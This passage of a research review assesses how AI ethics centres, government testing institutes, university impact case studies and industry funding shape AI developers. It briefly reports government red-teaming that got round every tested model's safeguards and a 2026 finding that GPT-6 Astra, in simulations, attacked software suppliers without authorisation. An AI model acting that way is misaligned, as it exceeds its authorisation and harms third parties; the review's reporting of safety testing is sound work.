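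Some indicators do measure more than disclosure. A company cannot disclose a policy that protects whistleblowers unless it has one, or publish the terms of a reward scheme for people who find flaws unless the scheme exists. Disclosure can also help others press for change, for example when a customer sees that a company's rival has reported its model's risks. Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies now describe how they prevent the theft of their models, partly because the index had led some of them to make new disclosures. A company may have tightened its security before describing it, but its score would be the same if it had only written down what it already did.

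### Government testing before release

Government institutes that test models before release often get access that no customer has. From May to August 2025, researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute worked with OpenAI to strengthen the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. According to the security news site CyberScoop, OpenAI gave the researchers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with the safeguards removed, internal guidance on its safety policies and access to the models it uses for monitoring.

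According to the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI changed its product, its policy enforcement and the training of its monitoring systems after the British institute reported more than a dozen weaknesses. The American institute, CAISI, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. OpenAI has publicly credited its work with both institutes for making widely used products more secure. Anthropic also works with them.

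These were quick changes to products, whereas company ethics staff found it hard to get anything changed shortly before a launch. The difference probably comes more from the kind of problem than from the institutes' authority, since the companies take part voluntarily. A security flaw can harm the company's own customers, its cause is usually clear, and an engineer can fix it without giving up a feature. A finding that the company should not offer the product at all has none of these advantages.

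The accounts come from organisations that benefit from reporting success. OpenAI chooses which fixes to credit and has no reason to list the warnings it rejected. The AI Security Institute has to show ministers that its budget is well spent. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, which accompanied the companies' own posts, also lists informing governments as an aim of this work, and that aim could be met even if no product changed.

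Companies also employ their own testers and pay outsiders who report flaws, so somebody else might have found these weaknesses later. The institutes' testing could still have mattered, because an attacker might have found them first. To estimate how much the institutes add, a company could record which weaknesses its own staff had found before the government's testers reported them. A smaller overlap would mean the institutes had added more, at least for problems that both groups were looking for.

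MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) reports that the British institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and could still get round the safeguards of all of them, but that doing so took 40 times longer than it once had. This suggests that the safeguards improved, but it is weak evidence that the institute caused the improvement. Developers had their own reasons to strengthen safeguards, and the summary does not compare companies that worked closely with the institute with those that did not.

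Access can also give an institute a larger audience. In 2026 the British institute was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test its Mythos model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. People who defend computer systems could use such findings to prepare, whether or not Anthropic changed the model.

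The AI Security Institute also publishes unflattering results, which is some evidence that access doesn't make testers timid. On 28 September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than the company's earlier models. On the same day OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra.

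The institute's publication can hardly have caused a decision that OpenAI confirmed the same day. If its testing played a part, OpenAI must have learned the results privately beforehand. Evidence of this kind of influence therefore depends heavily on what the two sides choose to reveal.

### The auditors of 2026

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the US government's AI task force to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that each must also form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models. The companies set January dates for standards on internal controls and for reviews by their boards, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

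The commitment is part of an accord the companies signed in September. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as non-binding, and Faisal notes there is no penalty for missing the date. A company that hires an auditor on time will have kept its promise even if the auditor never changes a product.

A centre could become one of these auditors, or supply the tests that a commercial auditor uses. The second role may suit most centres better, because a company can more easily replace an auditor whose reports it dislikes than get rid of a test that several auditors use.

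Auditors could also examine how a company works, as well as testing the finished model. Raji and colleagues recommend this for AI and point to tax enforcement in Australia and Malaysia. Auditors there got companies to pay more of the tax they owed by checking whether they followed a proper process, as well as inspecting the accounts they submitted. For an AI developer, this might mean checking who can stop a release and whether anyone has done so, since a company may find it harder to invent a history of careful decisions than to pass one test.

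Comparing the six companies with one another would show little about the auditors' effect, because all six have the same deadline. Researchers could instead compare them with developers outside the accord, such as Amazon and Mistral, provided that they measured both groups before the auditors started work. The face-recognition retest had no such earlier measurement for Amazon and Kairos. The researchers should publish some of the tests and keep others secret. If the six improved only on the published tests, the auditors would probably have improved the companies' scores more than their products.

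## Official reviews and histories of individual centres

Funders audit centres by counting outputs each year, reading impact case studies, sending in panels of experts or assessing value for money. A centre usually knows in advance which of these to expect and can prepare for it.

### How funders judge impact

Annual counts favour centres that produce a lot. The Alan Turing Institute's web page on the impact of its public policy programme has 21 entries. Nine report the results of surveys or other research, such as the finding that seven in ten Premier League footballers face abuse on Twitter. Only one headline, about the Council of Europe, states that another organisation adopted something the institute had made. A centre can lengthen such a list by splitting one project into several reports, or by polling the public on a subject that journalists like to cover.

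Value-for-money assessments compare benefits with costs, so they favour benefits that can be priced. They also tempt centres to claim full credit for a shared success. Suppose three centres, each costing £2 million, together persuade a ministry to make a change worth £6 million. If each claims the full benefit, each can report a return of £3 for every £1 spent, although the three together only broke even. A warning that stops a harmful product is even harder to value, because the harm never happens.

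Expert panels can question staff and ask for internal documents, so they are harder to impress with numbers. They tend to favour centres that have a clear strategy and good relations with the interviewees. A centre can prepare by polishing its strategy, choosing which programmes to present and suggesting friendly partners as interviewees.

Britain has the most elaborate system. Every few years the public bodies that fund universities run the Research Excellence Framework (REF), in which experts grade research, and the grades help decide how much money each university gets. Since 2014 universities have also had to submit impact case studies, which describe how research changed something outside academia. RAND Europe's *Data enhancement and analysis of the REF 2021 Impact Case Studies* (2023) covers more than 6,000 of them. The form allows about 750 words on the impact and up to ten sources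 to support it. This format favours cases with a named user, a clear link from a paper to a change, and many people affected. But the form has no section for what would have happened without the research, and departments submit only their best cases.

The REF grades subjects at universities, not centres. The University of Cambridge included the work of its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in a larger joint submission. More than half of that submission received the top rating, but that rating is weak evidence about either centre.

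Charitable funders also publish evaluations, as the Knight Foundation (2022) did for the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, which it had helped to fund. The summary begins with outside events of 2016 that would affect research, policy and public debate on AI. This context is useful because it shows that the initiative's subject was already attracting attention.

### An Oxford case study, claim by claim

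Sandra Wachter, a lawyer at the interdisciplinary Oxford Internet Institute, worked with Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist, and Chris Russell, a machine-learning researcher. The University of Oxford's *Increasing Transparency and Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, a case study submitted in law for the 2021 REF, credits her research with changes to European guidance and to products at Google and Amazon. The case study is useful here because it makes specific claims about developers and lists its evidence.

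Oxford's first claim is that Wachter gave evidence to a House of Lords committee on 31 October 2017 and that the Lords "subsequently" submitted amendments demanding a right to an explanation of automated decisions. But the list of amendments that Oxford cites is dated 24 October, so her evidence to the committee cannot have prompted them. Her 2017 paper with two colleagues, which argued that the European Union's data protection law did not give people such a right, might have prompted them. The amendments were unsuccessful.

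The claim about European regulators is stronger. Wachter had pointed out that a company could avoid the law's limits on fully automated decisions by having a person nominally approve each one. In 2018 the Article 29 Working Party, a group of European data protection regulators, advised that human involvement must be meaningful, not a token gesture. Its guidelines listed two of her papers as further reading. The regulators clearly knew about the research and closed the gap it described, but the gap was fairly obvious, and they might have closed it without the research.

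Oxford also claims Wachter's work heavily influenced guidance on explaining AI decisions from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator. The Alan Turing Institute says it co-produced the same guidance. Both claims may be true, but a funder who added up the two institutions' successes would count one document twice. The research could also be counted twice, because Wachter began the 2017 paper while working at the Turing Institute, and she and her two co-authors all listed the institute among their affiliations on her next paper.

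That next paper supplied the idea that companies took up. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people an account of what would have changed a decision. For example, a bank might tell a rejected customer that it would have approved the loan if her income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. (The term "counterfactual" refers here to the customer's data, and not to a world without the centre.) To find such an explanation, a computer searches for altered data *x*′ that make this sum as small as possible:

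λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *f*(*x*′) is the model's result for the altered data, *y*′ is the result the customer wanted, and *d* measures how far the altered data are from her real data *x*. The weight λ sets how much importance the search gives to reaching the wanted result. Companies probably found the idea easier to accept because they do not have to reveal how their models work.

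In September 2018, ten months after the paper appeared online, Google released the What-If Tool, which helps developers examine their models. According to Oxford, Google acknowledges that the research underpins the tool. The tool finds the most similar real example in the data that received a different result, whereas the paper's method calculates a hypothetical one, so Google seems to have taken the idea more than the method. The tool is optional, so its release does not show that anyone received a better explanation. DeepMind, which Google's parent company owns, helped fund Wachter's research.

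The Amazon claim is the best documented. In December 2020 Amazon added SageMaker Clarify to its machine-learning service. One of the software's tests for bias is conditional demographic disparity, a measure that Wachter's team had proposed. To calculate it for a hiring system, a company takes each job and subtracts women's share of the accepted applicants from their share of the rejected ones. It then averages the results, giving more weight to jobs with more applicants.

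Suppose 80 women and 20 men apply for a competitive job, and the company accepts 20% of each. For an easier job, 20 women and 80 men apply, and the company accepts 60% of each. Overall, women make up 60% of the rejected applicants but 35% of the accepted ones, a gap of 25 percentage points. Within each job the gap is zero, so the conditional measure is zero too. The result depends on the choice of groups, and a court might ask why so many women had applied for the harder job to get.

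Amazon Science's *How a paper by three Oxford academics influenced AWS bias and explainability* credits the paper and describes Russell as "now an Amazon senior applied scientist". If he was already working with Amazon when its engineers built Clarify, the measure may have reached the product through him as much as through the paper. Either way, Amazon confirms that a centre's research shaped part of its product.

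The paper contributed only a small part of Clarify, however. Amazon Web Services' *Detect Bias in ML Data, Models & Explain Predictions* (2023) lists eight measures for checking data before training and 13 for checking a model afterwards. Without the paper, Amazon would probably still have released Clarify with the other measures. ITPro's *What is Amazon's anti-AI bias tool SageMaker Clarify?* reports that the software explains predictions with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each piece of data contributed to a result. Oxford's summary gives the impression that Amazon had adopted counterfactual explanations instead.

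The remaining claims are weaker. Oxford lists IBM, Accenture, Vodafone's South African business and the drone insurer Flock among companies that put counterfactual explanations into their products. It names a contact at Vodafone to confirm that company's use, but cites no source for the other three. Accenture described a proof of concept that it had piloted with one consumer goods company. Oxford also claims that the work affects "millions of people in all sectors", but none of its listed sources gives a count. Clarify had been available for less than a month when the assessment period ended.

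Even after these deductions, the work achieved more than most centres can show, since it shaped part of Amazon's software and probably a feature of Google's. The exaggeration concerns the work's reach, which the REF rewards. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Impact* later described "bias-detection tools adopted by major tech companies", but the case study documents only one such tool, at one company.

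This kind of influence may not require a centre. REF 2021's *Improving the Design of Intelligible AI at Microsoft* credits the research of one academic, Sandis, with affecting Microsoft's ethics standards through a continuing collaboration. The account is also self-reported, but it fits the interview evidence that lasting contact with people inside a company matters.

### The Alan Turing Institute under review

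The Turing Institute opened in 2015 as a joint venture between universities and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a state funder now part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). Its March 2023 strategy set three "grand challenges" in defence and national security, the environment, and health. That year EPSRC appointed a panel to review the institute's first five years.

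The panel had a university vice-chancellor as chair and six outside members, two from the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. The EPSRC official responsible for acting on the panel's advice also sat with it as an adviser. The panel examined documents and interviewed the institute's staff, partners and critics between May and December 2023.

EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024) praised the institute's research. The panel saw "clear value" in its work and recommended at least £15 million a year in core funding for another five years. One project with Britain's air traffic controllers had produced an AI system that managed a section of airspace in live trials. Another had brought statisticians and machine-learning researchers together to answer the government's questions about COVID-19. The panel thought a single university would have struggled to organise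 such work.

The panel was much more critical of how the institute was run. Each trustee could veto decisions, and the founding universities still had a strong influence on the board although they no longer paid core funding. The panel said this structure hindered the institute's national role. Other universities complained that the institute competed with them for grants. The panel could not tell from the documents how the institute had spent its core grant. It made future funding conditional on new governance, a clearer strategy, a plan for carrying it out and a five-year financial plan.

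The panel put some of the blame on the funder, EPSRC, saying that its practice in the preceding years of awarding core money one year at a time had prevented longer-term planning. The government then announced £100 million over five years, a third more than the panel's minimum. Former prime minister Tony Blair and former foreign secretary William Hague had already recommended winding down the institute's functions, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024).

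In July 2025 Peter Kyle, the science and technology secretary, wrote to the chair of the Alan Turing Institute. The BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* reported that he wanted defence and security at the core of its work and suggested new leadership to match. He acknowledged that the institute was independent (Villegas 2025, *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence*). But most of its £45 million income in the year to March 2024 had come from government, and staff said he had threatened to withdraw funding. Yet Kyle also wanted the institute to depend less on government money from 2026–27, according to Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* (2025).

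Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* reported that the institute had removed 78 projects from its portfolio. About 50 of its more than 400 staff learned they might lose their jobs, and some staff complained to the charity regulator. The chief executive, Jean Innes, resigned. In Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*, the Liberal Democrat peer Timothy Clement-Jones objected to using the defence focus as "cover for broader institutional failure". By then Liz Kendall had replaced Kyle.

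The letter probably did not cause all of these cuts. The 2023 strategy had already narrowed the institute's work, the 2024 panel had asked which activities the institute would end, and dozens of staff had protested about cost cuts the year before the letter. Kyle's demand that work outside defence should support the defence mission was new.

UKRI's midterm review then endorsed much of what the minister had asked for. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* reports that the panel found scientific excellence, but considered strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". The panel recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core, stronger governance, more outside scientific scrutiny and better representation of key stakeholders. It also recommended that the institute and EPSRC agree on a framework for measuring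 value for money, which they had not done when the panel made its judgement.

The standard had also changed. In 2024 the panel supported three missions and wanted the institute to serve the whole research community, but two years later UKRI's reviewers wanted one mission. An institute that kept doing exactly what the first panel approved could have scored worse in the second review.

UKRI gave the new chief executive, who started in May 2026, until September to produce a plan for independent assessors to examine. On 30 November, Times Higher Education reported that a midterm review had found "positive progress" on value for money. A few months is too short for new research programmes to show results, so this more favourable verdict probably reflects plans and management more than the effects of research.

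This is capture by a funder, though an elected government has a better claim than a company to set a centre's questions. The shift may also increase the institute's influence over military systems. The armed forces commission and use AI, so a defence institute might affect what they build more directly than an ethics team affects a commercial chatbot. But the institute would have less time for problems that mainly affect people outside defence, such as unfair decisions about welfare benefits.

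### The Turing Institute's ethics guidance

In 2019 David Leslie, who directs the institute's ethics research, wrote a guide to AI ethics and safety for public bodies, and the government published it as official guidance. The 2024 panel probably had this guide in mind when it praised the institute for producing the first internationally recognised guidance on AI for policymakers. The panel found that some departments trusted the institute's advice, but others said the institute could not respond fast enough.

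The institute's own web page lists several other users of its ethics work. Its staff worked on digital ethics with Greater Manchester, and on a data charter that residents of the London borough of Camden helped write. An organisation that studies children's social care published the institute's ethics review of machine learning in that field. The Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, adopted the institute's method for assessing the risks that AI systems pose to human rights.

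The Council of Europe's decision is the easiest to check, because the organisation keeps its own records. It is also good evidence that the institute contributed, since the council adopted a method that the institute's researchers had developed. But the method is voluntary, so its adoption does not show that any government has redesigned or abandoned an AI system as a result. The other examples show that public bodies worked with the institute, but not what those bodies would have done without it.

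A better test would be whether the institute's guidance changed decisions. British public bodies now publish records of some of the algorithms they use. Researchers could search these records for mentions of the guidance, then ask the officials which systems they had altered or dropped because of it. If officials had also required suppliers to meet the guidance, the institute would have influenced developers through public contracts.

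Neither official review attempted anything like this. The 2024 review assessed the programme's quality, strategy, leadership and added value. Added value covered economic value and effects on the AI community and wider society, so the panel could have asked whether developers had changed their products, but it reported no example of a leading AI company doing so. None of UKRI's published recommendations from 2026 mentions AI ethics or developers' products.

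The first panel wanted ethical insights to become a standard part of the institute's research programmes, which suggests that they were not yet. It listed this among its "suggested actions", the lowest of three levels of urgency. If ethicists have trouble reaching engineers in their own institute, they will probably find it even harder to reach engineers at a company.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

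The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Its researchers came from philosophy, mathematics, computer science and other fields. They studied existential risks, which are threats that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's potential. The institute closed in April 2024.

The Future of Humanity Institute's best-known work is Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), about how people could control machines much more intelligent than themselves. The book helped to popularise the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence and its goals can vary independently, so a very capable AI would not automatically share human values. The institute seems to have published no annual reports during the period when the book came out, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, and the book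 would have added only one item to an annual count of outputs.

Oxford submitted case studies on the institute to both the 2014 and 2021 assessments. The first, *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, relied largely on invitations to advise, public lectures and interviews. These show that people wanted to hear from Bostrom, but not that what he said changed a decision.

The second, the University of Oxford's *AI*, is more specific, reporting that *Superintelligence* sold over 250,000 copies and reached more than seven million people. The seven million figure matches the combined views of Bostrom's TED talk, about 4.8 million on TED's website and 2.2 million on YouTube. But one person can account for several views, and someone who watched the talk has not necessarily read the book.

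Most of the policy influence Oxford claims for the institute goes no further than recommendations. After one of the institute's researchers gave evidence, a House of Commons committee recommended a standing commission on AI. A Lords committee recommended more money for doctoral places after Bostrom's testimony, but many universities would have welcomed that money, and the idea hardly depended on the institute. A parliamentary group quoted Allan Dafoe, who led the institute's research on AI governance, saying that AI was both a national and an international issue. The group then recommended considering both aspects, which hardly changes policy.

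Oxford's case study credits researchers at the institute "led by Miles Brundage" with contributing to OpenAI's 2020 report on how developers could support their safety claims. OpenAI then said it would adopt several of the recommendations. But the attribution is wrong. The case study's staff list shows that Brundage left Oxford in August 2018, and he was working at OpenAI when the report appeared, so the company was partly taking advice from its own employee. This weakens the claim that the institute advised OpenAI from outside, but fits the idea that centres influence developers through the people they train.

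Other careers suggest a similar influence. Jade Leung, later of OpenAI and the AI Security Institute, co-wrote a paper with Future of Humanity Institute researchers on how companies might share very large profits from AI. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped found Anthropic, co-wrote a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI with several of the Future of Humanity Institute's staff. Both were already at OpenAI, so the influence may have run in either direction.

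The institute's largest effect was probably on philanthropic funding. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, had committed about $115 million since 2015 to work on risks from advanced AI. In 2016 its chief executive publicly named *Superintelligence* among the reasons he had come to take those risks seriously. His explanation is more convincing than the testimonial Open Philanthropy supplied in 2020, because he gave it years before Oxford needed evidence for the REF, and by 2020 Open Philanthropy had funded the institute.

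The institute's money and reputation did not prevent its closure. Its staff reported that its host, the Faculty of Philosophy, stopped it from raising funds and hiring from 2020, then decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Timelines Wiki links the closure to internal problems in 2023, including a controversy over Bostrom, who apologised that January for a racist email he had written in the 1990s. The controversy may have worsened the conflict with the faculty, but it cannot have started it, because the conflict began in 2020. The institute depended on a department for its appointments, a weakness that Cummings and Kiesler described in university centres generally.

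Part of the work continued at the Centre for the Governance of AI, an independent non-profit. It began as the institute's governance group, which had already left Oxford in 2021. A funder that looked only at whether the original institute survived would miss that work.

*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is the institute's final report, written by one of its long-serving researchers. Sandberg argues that the institute was influential, citing its hundreds of papers, its dozens of conferences and workshops, greater awareness of existential risk, effects on policy and the new organisations it inspired. The new organisations are the best evidence, because their founders can say what led them to start. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California was working on dangers from advanced AI before the Oxford institute opened, so some of the ideas would have spread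 without Oxford, though probably more slowly and with less academic respectability.

### What single histories can show

A detailed history can rule out a cause. The dates show that Wachter's testimony did not produce the Lords amendments and that Brundage was not at Oxford when he worked on OpenAI's report. Such a history can also reveal a route of influence that nobody would have thought to count, such as a book that changed a grant-maker's mind.

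A history cannot show how often centres succeed. The REF's 6,000 case studies are all successes by the universities' own account, and nobody knows how many projects failed for each one. Small centres that close without a final report leave even less evidence. The people who remain to write a history also usually thought the work was worthwhile.

A centre's survival is also a poor measure of its influence. The Turing Institute kept its state funding through two critical reviews, partly because ministers wanted a national AI institute. The Future of Humanity Institute closed after helping to shift the priorities of a major grant-maker, so a study limited to centres that are still open would omit it.

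Funders could reduce the bias by choosing projects at random and following each one, including those that had no effect. The 78 projects that the Turing Institute dropped from its portfolio would be a useful place to start. They would probably understate the institute's influence, because its managers were moving away from them, but nobody chose them to impress an assessor.

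## Studies of who pays and what that does to the research

Company money can change which questions a centre studies and what it reports finding. A company can also have power over researchers it has never paid, if they cannot work without its models, data or computing power. Each of these three forms of capture requires different evidence to detect. Detecting a shift in questions requires comparing many projects, since each may be sound by itself. Skewed findings show up when sponsored and independent researchers test the same thing and get different answers. Dependence is the easiest to measure, because researchers cite the models and datasets they use, but it shows only that a company could apply pressure.

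### Company money among AI ethics professors

The best-known count of professors funded by large technology companies is Abdalla and Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021). They listed the 267 tenure-track research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, and searched their websites and CVs for grants or awards from any of 14 large technology companies. They counted a professor as working on AI ethics if he or she had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

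| | All professors | Working on AI | Working on AI ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 267 | 135 | 49 |
| Had received company funding | 77 | 48 | 19 |
| Had not | 72 | 35 | 14 |
| Too little information | 118 | 52 | 16 |
| Funded, as a share of those with known funding | 52% | 58% | 58% |
| Funded, as a share of everyone | 29% | 36% | 39% |

The 58% figure for ethics professors is based on 33 people. If none of the 16 others had taken company money, the share would be 39%, and if all of them had, it would be 71%. Companies had also funded 58% of AI professors in general, so they do not seem to have singled out the ethicists. That fits an ordinary commercial interest in AI at least as well as a plan to win over critics. The figure also counts a single early-career prize the same as funding for a whole laboratory.

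Abdalla and Abdalla then widened the definition to include company money during graduate study and any past job at one of the companies, even an internship. By that definition, 32 of the 33 ethics professors with a known record (97%) had a financial link. This figure is probably too high, because one internship is enough to count a professor as having a link, while counting a professor as having none requires a full record. The 32 professors are 65% of all 49.

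The pair also looked outside computer science, at commentary in *Nature* and *Science* on the social effects of AI. Ten of the 17 articles had at least one author with a past or present financial link to the companies. None of these counts shows that the money changed what anyone wrote, and Abdalla and Abdalla do not say that it did. They think it works through incentives and long exposure to the companies' view of ethics, without any need for a plan. (Mohamed Abdalla had himself been an intern at Google.)

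### Choosing the questions

The tobacco industry is the best-documented case of a funder choosing research questions. In 1954, two years after *Reader's Digest* publicised the link between smoking and cancer, the companies promised in more than 400 American newspapers to cooperate with those who protect public health. They set up a council to fund independent scientists, with distinguished researchers as advisers. But lawyers often made the funding decisions, and they rejected proposals that acknowledged that nicotine was addictive or smoking dangerous. The companies instead paid for research on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds, and for basic cancer research unrelated to tobacco. Much of that research was good, and the companies later showed juries a list of the universities they had supported.

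Abdalla and Abdalla see the same pattern in technology companies, which began to fund AI ethics as public opinion turned against them in the late 2010s. The timing is similar, but the comparison is weak in other ways, some of which they acknowledge. Litigation forced the tobacco companies to release their internal documents, and there is no comparable record for AI. Google did tell scientists to "strike a positive tone", according to leaked instructions, but those scientists were its own employees. The harm from cigarettes is also much easier to establish than the harm from a recommendation algorithm. And a tobacco company had nothing to gain from an honest answer about smoking, whereas an AI developer often wants to know how its model fails. Company and public interests therefore overlap on many safety questions, though much less on whether a product should exist.

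The pair also admit that they chose tobacco partly to provoke a gut reaction, because academics who read early drafts could not see how funding might sway them. The comparison may have been a good way to teach the point, but a resemblance to tobacco is not evidence about AI.

Comparisons of what company and university researchers study are more informative. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, published from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, which left 3,578 university papers and 1,527 company ones. They then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risks that arise once a product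 is in use. The rates below are calculated from their counts.

| Subject | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Finance | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Advertising and hiring | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 4.2 | 4.6 |
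| Copyright | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect these risks, which took up about 4% of company papers, though the share for universities was only 6%. Company researchers wrote far less than academics about medicine and misinformation, about twice as much about accuracy, and roughly as much about persuasion and disclosure. Companies devoted a larger share of their research to safety and reliability in general, 16% against 12% for universities. The clearest difference is in ethics and bias, which Strauss and colleagues say only academics now study.

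This study compares employers, not funders, so it shows what companies study when they are free to choose. The smaller counts are fragile, since a company paper on persuasion counts only if its title or abstract contains one of the search terms, and there were six of them. The team also missed some of Meta's papers, and companies may have done work they never published.

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) reached a similar conclusion earlier. It used software to sort a large archive of AI preprints by topic, and found that research involving companies covered a narrower range of topics and had more influence on other researchers. This research concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and gave less attention to health and the ethics of AI. If academics follow the most influential work, companies can steer their research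 without funding it.

*A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research* (Berman, Williams and Cohen, 2024) draws on interviews with 90 members of six university AI networks in the United States, Britain and Australia. Some had adjusted their research to match what companies wanted, or described it differently so that it seemed to match. One humanities scholar's work would have looked more traditional if the scholar had been free to choose, but the scholar had shaped an agenda "that could get funded". Others worried that companies would lose interest in their subject. The published summary does not give the number who had changed direction, so it is unclear how common this was.

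### Shaping the findings

Medicine has much stronger evidence that sponsors affect findings, because medical researchers have studied the question for about 25 years. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane systematic review by Lundh and colleagues, pooled 75 papers. Studies funded by the maker of a drug or medical device were 27% more likely than other studies to find that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If 50 in every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 in every 100 sponsored ones would.

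Poor methods did not explain the gap, since the sponsored studies did as well as the others on standard checks for bias and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who is getting which treatment). But their conclusions matched their own results less often. Cochrane rated the evidence on whether products worked as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials of the same drugs under different funders, to address the objection that companies may simply back better drugs. Wyeth, for example, made the antidepressant Effexor, which did better than its rival Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone had funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker had paid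 for the trial.

Oostrom found that companies tended to test better drugs and compare them with weaker ones, which inflates simple counts of favourable results, but the 49% gap remained after she allowed for both. Most of the gap arose because trials in which the sponsor's drug did badly were less likely to be published, and it shrank when she added unpublished trials. She found no sign that sponsors had designed their trials differently in length, dose or choice of patients. So the published record was biased, even though the researchers who ran each trial may have done nothing wrong.

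There are good reasons to expect a similar effect in AI, since developers also decide which of their test results to release, and a sponsored test of a named AI product closely resembles a drug trial. But researchers can't measure the effect in the same way. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, they can compare medical trials because most include a funding declaration and trials in the same area are fairly uniform. Neither has been true of AI research. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that even within medicine, less is known about how sponsors affect basic science. Much of what an ethics centre produces is even less like a drug trial, since an argument about consent has no score that a sponsor could want to raise. The medical evidence therefore applies best to paid audits and evaluations,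 where it supports a conclusion about the direction of the bias but not its size.

The most detailed AI example is one such audit, which Christo Wilson and colleagues published in 2021 and presented at the AI ethics conference FAccT. They audited Pymetrics, a company whose software scores job applicants by their similarity to an employer's successful staff. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) reports that Pymetrics paid Wilson's team at Northeastern University, gave it the source code and agreed with it on the criteria for the test. Four of the audit paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive.

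The main criterion came from American employment guidelines, which say each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If the software passes 50 of every 100 men, it should pass at least 40 of every 100 women. The auditors found that it met this standard, and Pymetrics then advertised its product as independently audited. Young and colleagues object that the four-fifths rule is a narrow account of fairness, and that the arrangement left wider questions about power in hiring out of the audit. They also doubt that the team would have submitted the paper if the software had failed. This is a guess about one case, but Oostrom's results make it reasonable.

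In the auditors' defence, they disclosed the funding and the limits in their paper, and reported that the company had not altered the methods or the results. They would not have seen the source code without the company's cooperation. The conference's handling of the paper is more worrying. Reviewers did not know who had written it, and FAccT did not require authors to disclose funding at that stage, so the anonymity that protects authors from favouritism also hid the conflict of interest. Wilson sat on the conference's executive committee when it accepted the paper.

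Young and colleagues argue that FAccT as a whole depends too much on companies. Six of its 11 sponsors in 2021 were technology companies, and at least nine members of its steering committee worked for one. They think this pushes the conference towards technical fixes and away from people whom AI systems have harmed. But one audit and a list of sponsors cannot show how often company ties change what FAccT publishes. The conference has also accepted work that embarrassed its sponsors, including the critique by Young and colleagues and a paper Google had tried to suppress on the dangers of large language models.

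### Depending on company models and data

Researchers who take no company money may still need company products. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) took a random sample of 100 papers from a leading 2022 conference on language processing and recorded the models, datasets and earlier results that each relied on. Pre-trained models were used in 87 of the papers, including 43 of the 50 by purely academic teams. Companies helped produce most of the 2022 works of each type that these papers relied on, although only 13.3% of the field's papers that year had an author from a company.

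Aitken and colleagues stress that this is not proof of capture. Academics use company models because they are good and because training one costs too much. They cite an estimate of well over $1.3 million to train a model that was modest in size by 2023 standards. A company's control also depends on how researchers access its model. Once a researcher has downloaded a model, the company cannot take it back or see what she does with it. If she can use it only through the company's service, the company can change the model halfway through her study or close her account.

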